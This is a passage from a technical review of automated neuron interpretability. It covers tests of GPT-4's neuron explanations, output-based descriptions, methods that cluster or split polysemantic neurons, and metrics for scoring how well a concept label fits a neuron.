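On average, 64 per cent of the strings that fit an explanation activated the neuron (precision 0.64), and the explanation covered half of the strings that activated it (recall 0.50). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Randomly paired neurons and explanations scored 0, so the explanations did contain information about their neurons. Within this group, however, explanations with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

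Huang and colleagues describe how a faulty explanation can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" occurs in the test excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of finding it in at least one of five random excerpts is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. A test that deliberately includes "2001" reveals the mistake and gives the explanation a precision of 0.5.

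The errors often followed a pattern. The label "days of the week" left out the grammatical context, since its neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on" and tended not to activate on days without "on" before them. Another neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced the adjectives with their opposites, such as "negligible" with "drastic", its activations were about as high. They found antonyms among the errors for at least 6 of the 100 explanations they inspected. Most of the unexpected activations, however, came from words that were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent group of their own, as with polysemantic neurons in image networks. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had higher precision (0.78) than the rest (0.62).

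The test counted any activation above zero as a response, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that their best explanations covered most of a neuron's strongest responses. Some of the shortfall in recall may therefore come from weak activations that the explanations weren't meant to cover. This difference can't explain the low precision, because the test counted even weak activations on the described words as correct.

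Huang and colleagues also tested whether several neurons with similar explanations do better together. They trained a linear classifier to detect the described strings from the activations of N neurons, with these F1 scores:

| Neurons | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the most similar explanations | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Chosen at random | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

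The advantage over random neurons nearly disappeared at sixteen. As in the study by Fan and colleagues, a trained classifier can perform well with neurons that nobody chose for the concept.

Some explanations were also too vague to test precisely. More than 30 per cent of those in the GPT-2 XL dataset contain the phrase "related to". For an explanation such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", it's unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language because its meaning is fixed.

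### Swapping activations between sentences

A neuron may activate on years even if the model doesn't use it to work with years. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The year after 2023 is", which it correctly completes with 2024. They then replaced a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. They measured the percentage of sentence pairs for which the answer changed as predicted.

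The researchers designed two tasks for each of several common concepts, which together cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27 per cent of the total. The concepts included numbers, time expressions, verbs (with tasks such as changing the tense) and locations (with tasks such as naming a country's capital). Each test used 256 sentence pairs. The researchers swapped the activations of both single neurons and groups, choosing a given percentage of the neurons in one of three ways: at random, by how well GPT-4's explanations matched the concept, or by how much more strongly the neurons activated on the relevant words than on others.

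Neurons chosen by their explanations generally had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, except for numbers. Neurons chosen by their activations had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the 20 per cent that best tracked a concept accounted for 80 per cent of the layer's effect. None of the tasks revealed a neuron whose activation alone could change the answer.

The method that worked best here is essentially a supervised ranking like Probeless, since it compares a neuron's activations on words with and without a known property. It had an advantage because it used the test sentences themselves to choose the neurons, whereas GPT-4 wrote its explanations without being given the task. The result still matters for model editing, because for most of these concepts the explanations were no better than chance at indicating which neurons to change.

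### Describing what a neuron does to the output

Explanations based on top examples describe what activates a neuron, but steering or editing a model requires knowing what the neuron does once active. In the formula given earlier for the feed-forward part, h = act(h̃ W₁) W₂, each neuron has one column of W₁ and one row of W₂. The column determines which inputs activate the neuron. The row is a vector that is multiplied by the neuron's activation and added to the layer's output.

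Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to describe this vector. VocabProj converts it into one score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

where v is the neuron's output vector, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix with which the model turns its last layer into scores for the next token. High scores belong to tokens that the neuron makes more likely, and low scores to tokens that it makes less likely. A language model then writes a description from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. This takes a single matrix multiplication and no probing dataset.

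TokenChange directly measures a neuron's effect on the model's output. It runs the model on 32 random prompts, sets the neuron to a high activation, and records the average change in each token's score. It is slower than VocabProj but, unlike VocabProj, includes what later layers do with the neuron's output.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones based on top examples, using neurons from Llama 3.1 and autoencoder latents from several models. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to its description and five that should not. A description passed if the first five produced a higher mean activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random units. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched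 the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions from top examples did better than output-based ones on the input test but worse on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence, or placing the separate descriptions side by side, worked better than having a language model merge the descriptions into one summary.

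### Why input and output descriptions can disagree

The two descriptions can both be correct and still differ, because a neuron's input and output weights need not represent the same concept. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Its top examples would look the same whether it made a capital letter more likely in the next word or helped the model count sentences.

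The difference between the input-based and output-based descriptions is sometimes informative. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show a unit that activates on text about business and financial competition but makes words about war more likely. Together, the descriptions suggest that the unit contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but neither description would show this alone. In other cases, the output-based description is just a more abstract version of the input-based one. *ADAG* (2026) keeps the two kinds of evidence separate, using one prompt to describe what activates a neuron and another to describe the continuations it contributes to.

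Noise can also cause a disagreement. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the tokens that a unit promotes or suppresses often include unrelated ones, and combining them with the tokens that activate the unit helps filter out the unrelated ones. VocabProj is less suited to early layers in some models, because later layers still transform the output before W_U turns it into token scores.

Output-based descriptions can also help find activating examples. Some autoencoder latents seem "dead" because nothing in the probing dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to find inputs that activated such latents in Gemma 2. The latents had seemed dead because the dataset lacked suitable inputs, which did not prove that they had no function.

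*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses a neuron's weights to split it into several meanings. Its method, ROTATE, searches close to the weights for directions that strongly affect a few tokens and barely affect the rest. The search needs no text, although the researchers also used activating excerpts to describe the directions for their tests. In direct comparisons, neuron descriptions that combined several directions won two to three times as often as descriptions from top examples. The individual directions were less reliable. Depending on the model and layer, between 46 and 71 per cent of their descriptions led to new text that activated the neuron significantly more than neutral text did, compared with 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline.

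## Grouping activating examples without naming them

Some neurons need more than one label. One neuron in the FALCON study, for example, responded to both mushrooms and water towers. A formula can join these two concepts with OR only if people have annotated both. Another approach is to sort the top examples into groups first and name the groups later or not at all.

### Clustering one neuron's examples

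The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Collect the neuron's most-activating examples and crop them to the active region.
2. Turn each crop into an embedding with a model such as CLIP.
3. Group nearby embeddings with a clustering algorithm such as K-Means.
4. Treat each group as one meaning of the neuron.

K-Means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the neuron has only one meaning. The silhouette coefficient helps to check whether the groups are really separate. For one example, it is

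s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the mean distance to the other examples in the same group and b is the mean distance to those in the nearest other group. If a mushroom crop has a mean distance of 0.2 from the other mushrooms and 0.8 from the water towers, s is 0.75. If the neuron responds only to mushrooms and the algorithm splits them into brown and white ones, the distances might be 0.18 and 0.20, and s is only 0.1.

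The fourth step is an assumption that can be wrong even when the groups are clearly separate. Mushrooms and water towers both have a wide top on a narrow stem. If the neuron responds to this shape, it has a single meaning, but its examples form two clusters because CLIP's embeddings mostly reflect the kind of object pictured.

The embedding of a text excerpt mostly reflects its topic, while the neuron may respond to one word in it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a small embedding model to measure how similar the activating excerpts of each sparse-autoencoder latent are to each other. The scores correlated with human judgments of the same latents at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given the excerpts with the active tokens highlighted. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model was not sensitive enough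 to the active token.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, turn this procedure into a score for how clearly a neuron's examples divide into separate meanings. They took the 50 most-activating crops for each channel in two late layers of a ResNet-50 and tried two to five clusters. The index is the product of three parts:

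PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

S is the average silhouette of the best clustering. Q measures how well the clusters match the images' class labels. D measures how clearly the best of 1,602 text prompts fits each cluster better than the second best. Only S uses neither class labels nor text, so the full index is not a purely unlabelled method.

The hats show that each part is scored against a random baseline. Gupta and Kumar compute how many standard deviations the real value lies above the baseline's mean, then use the sigmoid function to convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. A neuron at chance level gets 0.5 for each part and 0.5³ = 0.125 overall. The index separated real neurons from the baseline with an AUC of 0.987 in the last layer and 0.940 in the layer before it.

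These figures are less convincing because the baseline for S is flawed. It applies a random rotation to all of a neuron's embeddings, which leaves every distance unchanged, so any clustering has exactly the same silhouette afterwards. Gupta and Kumar expect the rotation to destroy the clusters. The AUC of 1.000 they report for S alone in the last layer therefore can't show that the clusters are better than chance. The baseline for Q is sounder because it shuffles the cluster assignments, and Q alone reached an AUC of 0.934. However, a neuron for dogs could also score well on Q if its clusters matched different breeds.

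The ranking of neurons also depends heavily on the number of crops. When Gupta and Kumar compared the ranking from 50 crops with rankings from fewer, the rank correlation was 0.21 with 10 crops, 0.41 with 30 and only 0.42 with 40, even though the top 50 crops include the top 40. A small change in the settings could therefore produce quite a different list of the "most polysemantic" neurons. Changing CLIP's text encoder also had a large effect, with a correlation of about 0.21 between the two sets of D scores.

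Gupta and Kumar also tested the clusters of ten high-scoring neurons by pasting crops into images. Replacing the most active part of an image with another crop from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15, relative to the neuron's typical range, while a crop from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are causally relevant. But a neuron with two meanings should respond to crops from either cluster, so the drop may mean the crop also has to fit the rest of the image.

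### Splitting a neuron with DUNE

DUNE, by Bağcı and colleagues, uses clusters of a neuron's top examples to replace the neuron with several subunits that add up to it exactly, whereas clustering alone leaves the neuron unchanged. It groups the examples by which units in the previous layer caused the activation, so it needs neither CLIP nor labels.

For each top example, DUNE multiplies the previous layer's activations q by the neuron's weights w, entry by entry, to get a list of each previous-layer unit's contribution. It scales these lists to the same vector length and clusters them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups, determines how many there are and leaves out stray points. DUNE then divides the neuron's weights among subunits, one for each cluster. If a unit in the previous layer contributes much more to some clusters than to the rest, only those clusters' subunits receive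 its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally.

Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and violins and has three inputs.

| Unit in the previous layer | Original weight | Weight in subunit 1 | Weight in subunit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Strings | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bright light | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a picture of a dog, the three inputs might be 4, 0 and 1. The original neuron computes 8 + 0 + 1 = 9, while the subunits compute 8.5 and 0.5, which add up to 9. For a picture of a violin with inputs of 0, 3 and 1, the original neuron computes 10 and the subunits compute 0.5 and 9.5. The rest of the network receives the sum of the subunits, so its output doesn't change.

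Any division of the weights would preserve the sum, so this property doesn't show that the subunits are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues tested whether they are on DINOv2, a vision transformer. The table compares DUNE with some of the alternatives. The coherence score measures how similar a unit's top examples are, and the prediction score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activations on the whole dataset. The autoencoders had eight latents for every original neuron.

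| Units | Coherence | Prediction | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Principal components | 33.0 | 14.5 | 81.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

DUNE had the highest coherence and a small advantage in prediction. The coherence score uses the network's own representation of the images, so it may favour a method that forms its groups with the same network. When three vision-language models judged the top examples instead, DUNE came second of twelve, behind semi-NMF, a way of factorising activations that reduced accuracy by six points.

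The groups also depend on the previous layer. If a unit in that layer responds to both fur and strings, DUNE can't use it to separate dogs from violins. DUNE treats each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons may duplicate each other. It currently works only for linear layers and the simplest convolutions.

Bağcı and colleagues labelled the subunits in their examples by hand, but subunits can be useful without labels. In one experiment, they asked an image-captioning model whether a picture contained a cake and measured which subunits contributed most to "yes" rather than "no". Suppressing those subunits removed the cake from the caption. At several rates of removal, suppressing subunits kept more of the other objects in the captions than suppressing original neurons or autoencoder latents did.

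### Grouping excerpts or grouping descriptions

Two methods for language models look for several meanings in one neuron, but they write descriptions at different stages. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups the examples before describing them. It takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's mean activations, embeds them and sorts them into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 most-activating excerpts. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had listed as possibly having one meaning, the descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

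To test the descriptions, the researchers generated texts from them and measured how well the neuron's activations separated these texts from others. They repeated the test with randomly chosen descriptions of other neurons.

| Descriptions | AUC of the best of five | Average AUC of all five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| From other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Choosing the best of five descriptions raises the score even when the descriptions are wrong, so the averages are the fairer comparison. They show a real but modest effect. Since PRISM always makes five clusters, some clusters probably don't match anything the neuron responds to.

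*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite order. GPT-4o first drafts broad explanations from the top excerpts and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". The method then clusters these conditions with HDBSCAN and keeps one from each cluster. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, guided by a simulation score like the one Bills and colleagues used.

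Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, to between 0.39 and 0.66. They conclude that the method beats single-pass explanations, but they report scores only for NeuronScope with and without rewriting. They compare it with an existing single-description method through examples, without scores.

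NeuronScope found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in the Llama layers and 2.2 to 2.5 in the others. These numbers count clustered descriptions, which may not be separate meanings. For example, one neuron's three explanations were the word "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town, so these look like three guesses at how broad one meaning is.

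Errors in the first draft can also carry over into the final explanations. For a neuron that responds to computer code, one final explanation mentions oddly placed double braces. The prompts used double braces to highlight active tokens, so GPT-4o was probably describing the highlighting. The first draft for the same neuron had also mentioned calculations, but none of the six final explanations did. A method that groups the examples would at least keep the excerpts about calculations, even if no description covered them.

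### Changing the unit instead

Dictionary learning replaces the neurons with new directions in the layer's activation space. These directions can be found with sparse autoencoders or with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). NMF approximates a table of activations A as A ≈ ZDᵀ, where the columns of D are the directions, Z gives the amount of each direction in each input, and neither matrix has negative entries. If one direction stands for mushrooms and another for water towers, ranking the images by a single column of Z should give more uniform top examples than ranking them by the original neuron. The reconstruction is approximate, which is why accuracy fell for most of the alternatives to DUNE. New directions are not always clearer than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, the directions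 along which activations vary most, were easier to interpret than neurons in AlexNet, but in DINOv2 their top examples were slightly less coherent than those of the neurons.

### What people can predict from examples alone

If people understand a neuron from its examples, they should be able to predict its response to new inputs without a label. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on 767 units from nine image networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine from the bottom of its range, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Thirty people did this for each unit.

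Participants answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Larger networks and training datasets did not improve their accuracy, and synthesised images were less helpful than natural ones for every network tested with both.

However, the new images in this test also produced extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it on two networks with images from around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th. Units that people had found easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones. The participants had learned to recognise a unit's strongest responses, which is a much narrower skill than predicting its behaviour.

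In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used a similar test to compare neurons with dictionary directions in three online experiments with 481 participants. They noticed that people can sometimes succeed without finding the pattern. In one trial, it was enough to realise that the pattern had nothing to do with monkeys. In the second and third experiments, they therefore chose contrasting images from the same categories as the most-activating images, or from related ones.

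| Network | Contrasting images | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Related categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Related categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with directions than with neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage on the ResNet grew when Colin and colleagues made it harder to rely on categories. The ResNet was significantly easier to interpret than VGG16 with directions, but there was no significant difference between the networks with neurons.

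The experiments provide only limited evidence about dictionary learning in general. For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 most-activating images, used NMF to find ten directions, and tested only the direction that was most often the strongest. For the mushroom neuron, this selection might keep the mushrooms and discard the water towers. The results therefore show that a neuron's main component is more uniform than the neuron itself, but not that people could understand the complete set of directions. The researchers also didn't test sparse autoencoders.

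Paulo and Belrose tested autoencoder latents on a small language model. Participants saw five excerpts with some tokens highlighted and had to find the one that did not activate the latent. They succeeded 65 per cent of the time over 56 latents, and 78 per cent for the highest activations. Guessing would give 20 per cent. Accuracy was below 30 per cent for about one latent in seven. The participants were the researchers, so people without their experience might do worse.

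### What a group without a name is worth

Paulo and Belrose argue that a latent can be interpretable even if nobody can put its meaning into a few words, as long as people can tell what activates it. Grouping has an advantage here because it can reveal a pattern missing from every list of concepts, such as the vertical rails that Mu and Andreas recognised only by looking at a neuron's images.

A group of activating examples is hard to check without a name. Two people can both pick the right image while one has "crosswalk" in mind and the other "horizontal lines", and neither would notice the disagreement. A name makes the claim explicit, so others can look for counterexamples, generate test pictures or search thousands of neurons for the same concept. Without names, each unit needs its own human test, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet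 would cost about $25,000.

Naming the groups afterwards brings back the errors of the naming methods, as the modest average scores for PRISM's descriptions show. An auditor with a specific question can avoid many of these errors by naming only what the question requires. In the cake experiment, the researchers found only the subunits that mattered for cakes instead of labelling the whole set, and used the change in the caption to test whether they had found the right ones.

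## Scoring whether a label fits a neuron

The label "dog" can be wrong because the neuron is active on inputs without dogs or because it is inactive on inputs with them. A useful score should fall in both cases, but many scores in published studies fall in only one.

### Comparing activations with concept labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that nearly all the evaluations in 19 earlier studies amount to comparing two lists of numbers. For neuron k and label t, the lists are

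aₖ = [aₖ(x₁), …, aₖ(xₙ)]
c_t = [P(t | x₁), …, P(t | xₙ)]

A label can be scored by comparing the neuron's activation on each probing input with the probability that the label's concept is present in that input. The probabilities can come from annotations, human raters or a model, and the inputs can be images, pixels or tokens. Network Dissection, for example, compares a neuron's activations with human annotations of pixels. The inputs should differ from those used to produce the label, so that overfitting doesn't raise the score.

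For scores that need yes-or-no values, the neuron counts as active on a fixed share of the inputs, those with the highest activations, and the concept counts as present where its probability is at least 0.5. If the label is treated as predicting when the neuron is active, recall and precision mean the same as in the test by Huang and colleagues. Recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that contain the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. IoU is again the overlap divided by the union, counted here in inputs.

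Correlation uses the activations themselves, without a cut-off:

correlation = Σ (aₖ(xᵢ) − μₐ)(P(t | xᵢ) − μ_c) / (n σₐ σ_c)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two lists have no linear relationship.

Some papers instead treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps the meanings of recall and precision. Readers therefore have to check which definition a paper uses before comparing its scores with those in other papers.

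### "Animal", "dog" or "spaniel"

Suppose a neuron is active on 50 of 1,000 images. Animals appear in 400 images, including all 50 that activate the neuron. Dogs appear in 60, including 45 of the 50 that activate it. Spaniels appear in 10, all of which activate it.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.28 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
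| Spaniel | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The correlations treat activity as 1 or 0. For "dog", both lists are 1 on 4.5 per cent of the images, whereas unrelated lists would both be 1 on 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3 per cent. The difference is 0.042, and dividing it by the product of the lists' standard deviations, 0.0518, gives a correlation of 0.81.

"Dog" is the best of the three labels, and it scores highest on both IoU and correlation. Recall is highest for "animal", although 350 of the 400 animal pictures don't activate the neuron. Precision is highest for "spaniel", which leaves out 40 of the 50 pictures that activate it.

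The usual way to check labels with human raters has the same bias as recall. In the CLIP-Dissect study, for example, Oikarinen and Weng had raters judge whether a label matched a neuron's ten most-activating images. Every image in such a test activates the neuron, so raters can check only how many of them contain the concept. Some raters may mark "animal" down for being vague, but they see no evidence that it is wrong. Researchers use this test partly because it requires fewer labels. In the example, recall requires labels for 50 images, while the other scores require labels for all 1,000.

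### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by damaging correct concept labels in two ways, each of which should lower a reliable score. The missing labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the concept is about twice as common, which makes it too broad.

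The tests used real neurons from vision and language models and simulated neurons whose activity matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of neurons in every test. The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Failed |
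| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Failed |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Failed |
| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% | Failed |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Failed |
| Correlation of ranks | 64.1% | 49.2% | Failed |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Failed |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passed |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passed |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passed |
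| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passed |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passed |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the label and the neuron match. The mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs for the concept's probability. A version of the score CLIP-Dissect uses to choose labels gave mixed results, depending on its settings.

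Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. In the example, the label "unicorn" would have an accuracy of 0.95, since the neuron is inactive on 950 images and none of them shows a unicorn. For a simulated neuron active on a share γ of the inputs, accuracy falls by γ/2 in the missing labels test and by γ in the extra labels test. If γ is 1 in 10,000, accuracy hardly changes even though half the labels are wrong or missing. IoU falls by 0.5 in both tests, however rare the concept is. The problem with rare concepts matters especially for sparse autoencoder latents, which are designed to activate rarely.

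The mean activation difference fails because it favours narrow labels. If the example neuron outputs 1 when active and 0 otherwise, "dog" scores 0.75 − 0.005 = 0.745, but "spaniel" scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 because the 40 other active images barely raise the average over the remaining 990.

Correlation passes the test, but it fails when half of the test inputs come from the top of the neuron's range, as in some of the tests that Bills and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. For a simulated neuron active on one input in 1,000, the extra labels fall on about one in 1,000 of the other inputs, so 25 random inputs have a 2.5 per cent chance of including one. The score fell in 2.7 per cent of trials. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in explanations with high simulation scores. Weighting the inputs to correct for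 the uneven sampling would solve the problem.

Random changes to labels are artificial errors, but real errors often have the same form. The label "dog" is too narrow for a polysemantic neuron that responds to dogs and violins, and "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds. On an ImageNet classifier, replacing the random changes with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet led to nearly the same conclusions about which scores to trust.

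### Generated pictures leave labels missing

Tests that use an image generator usually count pictures generated from the label as positive examples and ordinary dataset images as negative ones. Some of the dataset images may also show the concept, so the missing labels problem is built into these tests. Researchers therefore tend to choose scores that missing labels hardly affect, such as INVERT's AUC or the mean activation difference, but these scores have difficulty detecting labels that are too narrow.

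*Contrastive Semantic Projection* points out that average activation on the generated pictures doesn't measure specificity, since a neuron may respond strongly to many prompts. The paper therefore also reports an AUC and a correlation with simulated activations.

Another solution is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing data, then combine the two in an F1 score. Huang and colleagues did this for language models. Alternatively, a second model could check each image for the concept, including the dataset images that the usual procedure assumes are negative.

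### Choosing among the scores that passed

Passing both sanity checks is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tested whether each score rated correct labels above incorrect ones, using neurons with known concepts, mostly output neurons of classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores close to 0, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. These results are weaker evidence than the sanity checks because output neurons may differ from neurons inside a network.

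F1 had the same result as IoU because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank labels in the same order.

Cosine similarity did well, but it has the serious flaw of depending on a neuron's average activation. In the example, with activations of 1 and 0, it is 0.82 for "dog" and 0.35 for "animal". Adding 1 to every activation changes these figures to 0.40 and 0.66, so "animal" now scores higher. The next layer could cancel out this constant, so adding it need not change what the network does. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the means first. When the researchers added 1 to the activations of known concept neurons in a bird classifier, cosine similarity's result on the test above fell from about 0.9 to under 0.05, while the results for the other scores did not change.

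Any score also depends on the sample of inputs, and a small sample can make a poor label look good by chance. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives bounds on this sampling error for accuracy, AUC and IoU.

### How often a neuron fires without its concept

Concept Induction's 80 per cent rule for confirming labels measures the share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron. This share is precision by the definitions above, but the method's developers call it recall because they treat the neuron as a detector.

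Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied the method to a network trained on ten types of scene from the SUN2012 collection. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, but between 23 and 78 per cent of the pictures retrieved for other labels also activated these neurons. One neuron was active on 97.5 per cent of car pictures and 72.8 per cent of the others. It was confirmed as a car neuron even though its mean activation on a separate set of pictures was 1.66 for cars and 1.59 for everything else, a difference that was not statistically significant. The crosswalk neuron was much more selective, and was active on 81 per cent of crosswalk pictures and 23 per cent of the others.

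Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, proposed reporting an error margin for each label, which is the percentage of pictures without the labelled concept that activate the neuron above a given threshold. The table shows the margins they measured with Google Images, using thresholds relative to each neuron's maximum activation.

| Label | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
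|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Buffet | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Building and dome | 78.2% | 45.1% | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| Central reservation | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |

A higher threshold greatly reduces false alarms but misses more pictures that show the concept. The crosswalk neuron's mean activation on new crosswalk pictures was 38 per cent of its maximum, so a threshold of 40 per cent would probably exclude many of them.

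Requiring several neurons to be active at once also helped. One skyscraper neuron was active on 99.4 per cent of skyscraper pictures and 54.9 per cent of other pictures. Four neurons, including this one, were all active on 80.6 per cent of skyscraper pictures and 13.1 per cent of others, so requiring all four missed more skyscrapers but produced far fewer false alarms.

Dalal and colleagues misinterpret the error margin when they write that if the buffet neuron exceeds 20 per cent of its maximum, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4 per cent of cases. That figure is the share of pictures without buffets that activate the neuron. The share of detections that are wrong also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet and all 10 activate the neuron. About 123 of the other 990 also activate it, so 123 of the 133 detections, or 92 per cent, are wrong.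 In the terms used above, the label's recall is 0.08.

The margins also varied between collections. The researchers had online workers add missing annotations to 1,050 images from ADE20K, the collection on which the network had trained, and hypothesised that the margins would be no higher there than on Google Images. Their test found significantly lower margins on ADE20K in 72 of 132 comparisons, but in some of the others the margins were higher. At the 40 per cent threshold, for example, the crosswalk neuron's margin was 1.5 per cent on Google Images and 9.8 per cent on ADE20K. A final test found lower margins on ADE20K overall, but it included only the comparisons that had already been significant, so it adds little evidence.

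### Predicting activations with SigLIP

Correlation requires a concept label for every test image, which is expensive to collect from people. In their paper on Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng use SigLIP to label the images instead, adapting the simulation method for text neurons. They set aside a fifth of the probing images (10,000 for ImageNet), which the labelling method may not use. They then predict the neuron's activations on these images by applying the weighted sum described earlier to SigLIP's probabilities, treating a single label as one concept with a weight of 1. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Liu and colleagues also use correlation on held-out data when simulating text neurons.

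The model embeds each image only once, as in CLIP-Dissect, so the test can use all the held-out images instead of a few top examples.

Correlation can make a prediction seem more accurate than it is. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in activations that a linear prediction accounts for, so the average correlation of 0.38 for Linear Explanations on a ResNet-50 corresponds to only about 14 per cent of the variation.

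Oikarinen and Weng also used the ablation score from the GPT-2 XL study, but measured changes in the network's loss instead of its next-token predictions. Because the score depends on the scale of the simulated activations, they first rescaled them using separate validation images. Linear Explanations with SigLIP averaged 0.073, and none of the older methods they tested exceeded 0.022. A score of 0 means the simulation does no better than the neuron's mean activation, so even the best explanations were poor substitutes for the neurons. Explanations with higher correlations also tended to score higher here, which supports using correlation as a guide that takes less computation.

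### When one model proposes and scores the label

A score can be misleadingly high if the same model chooses the label and judges it. For example, CLIP-Dissect labelled the probable stripe detector "zebra". If CLIP gives "zebra" a high probability for any striped picture and also simulates the neuron's activations, it will predict high activations for striped shirts. These predictions would match the neuron's real activations, so the label would get a good score, even though a person who relied on it would expect no response to the shirts.

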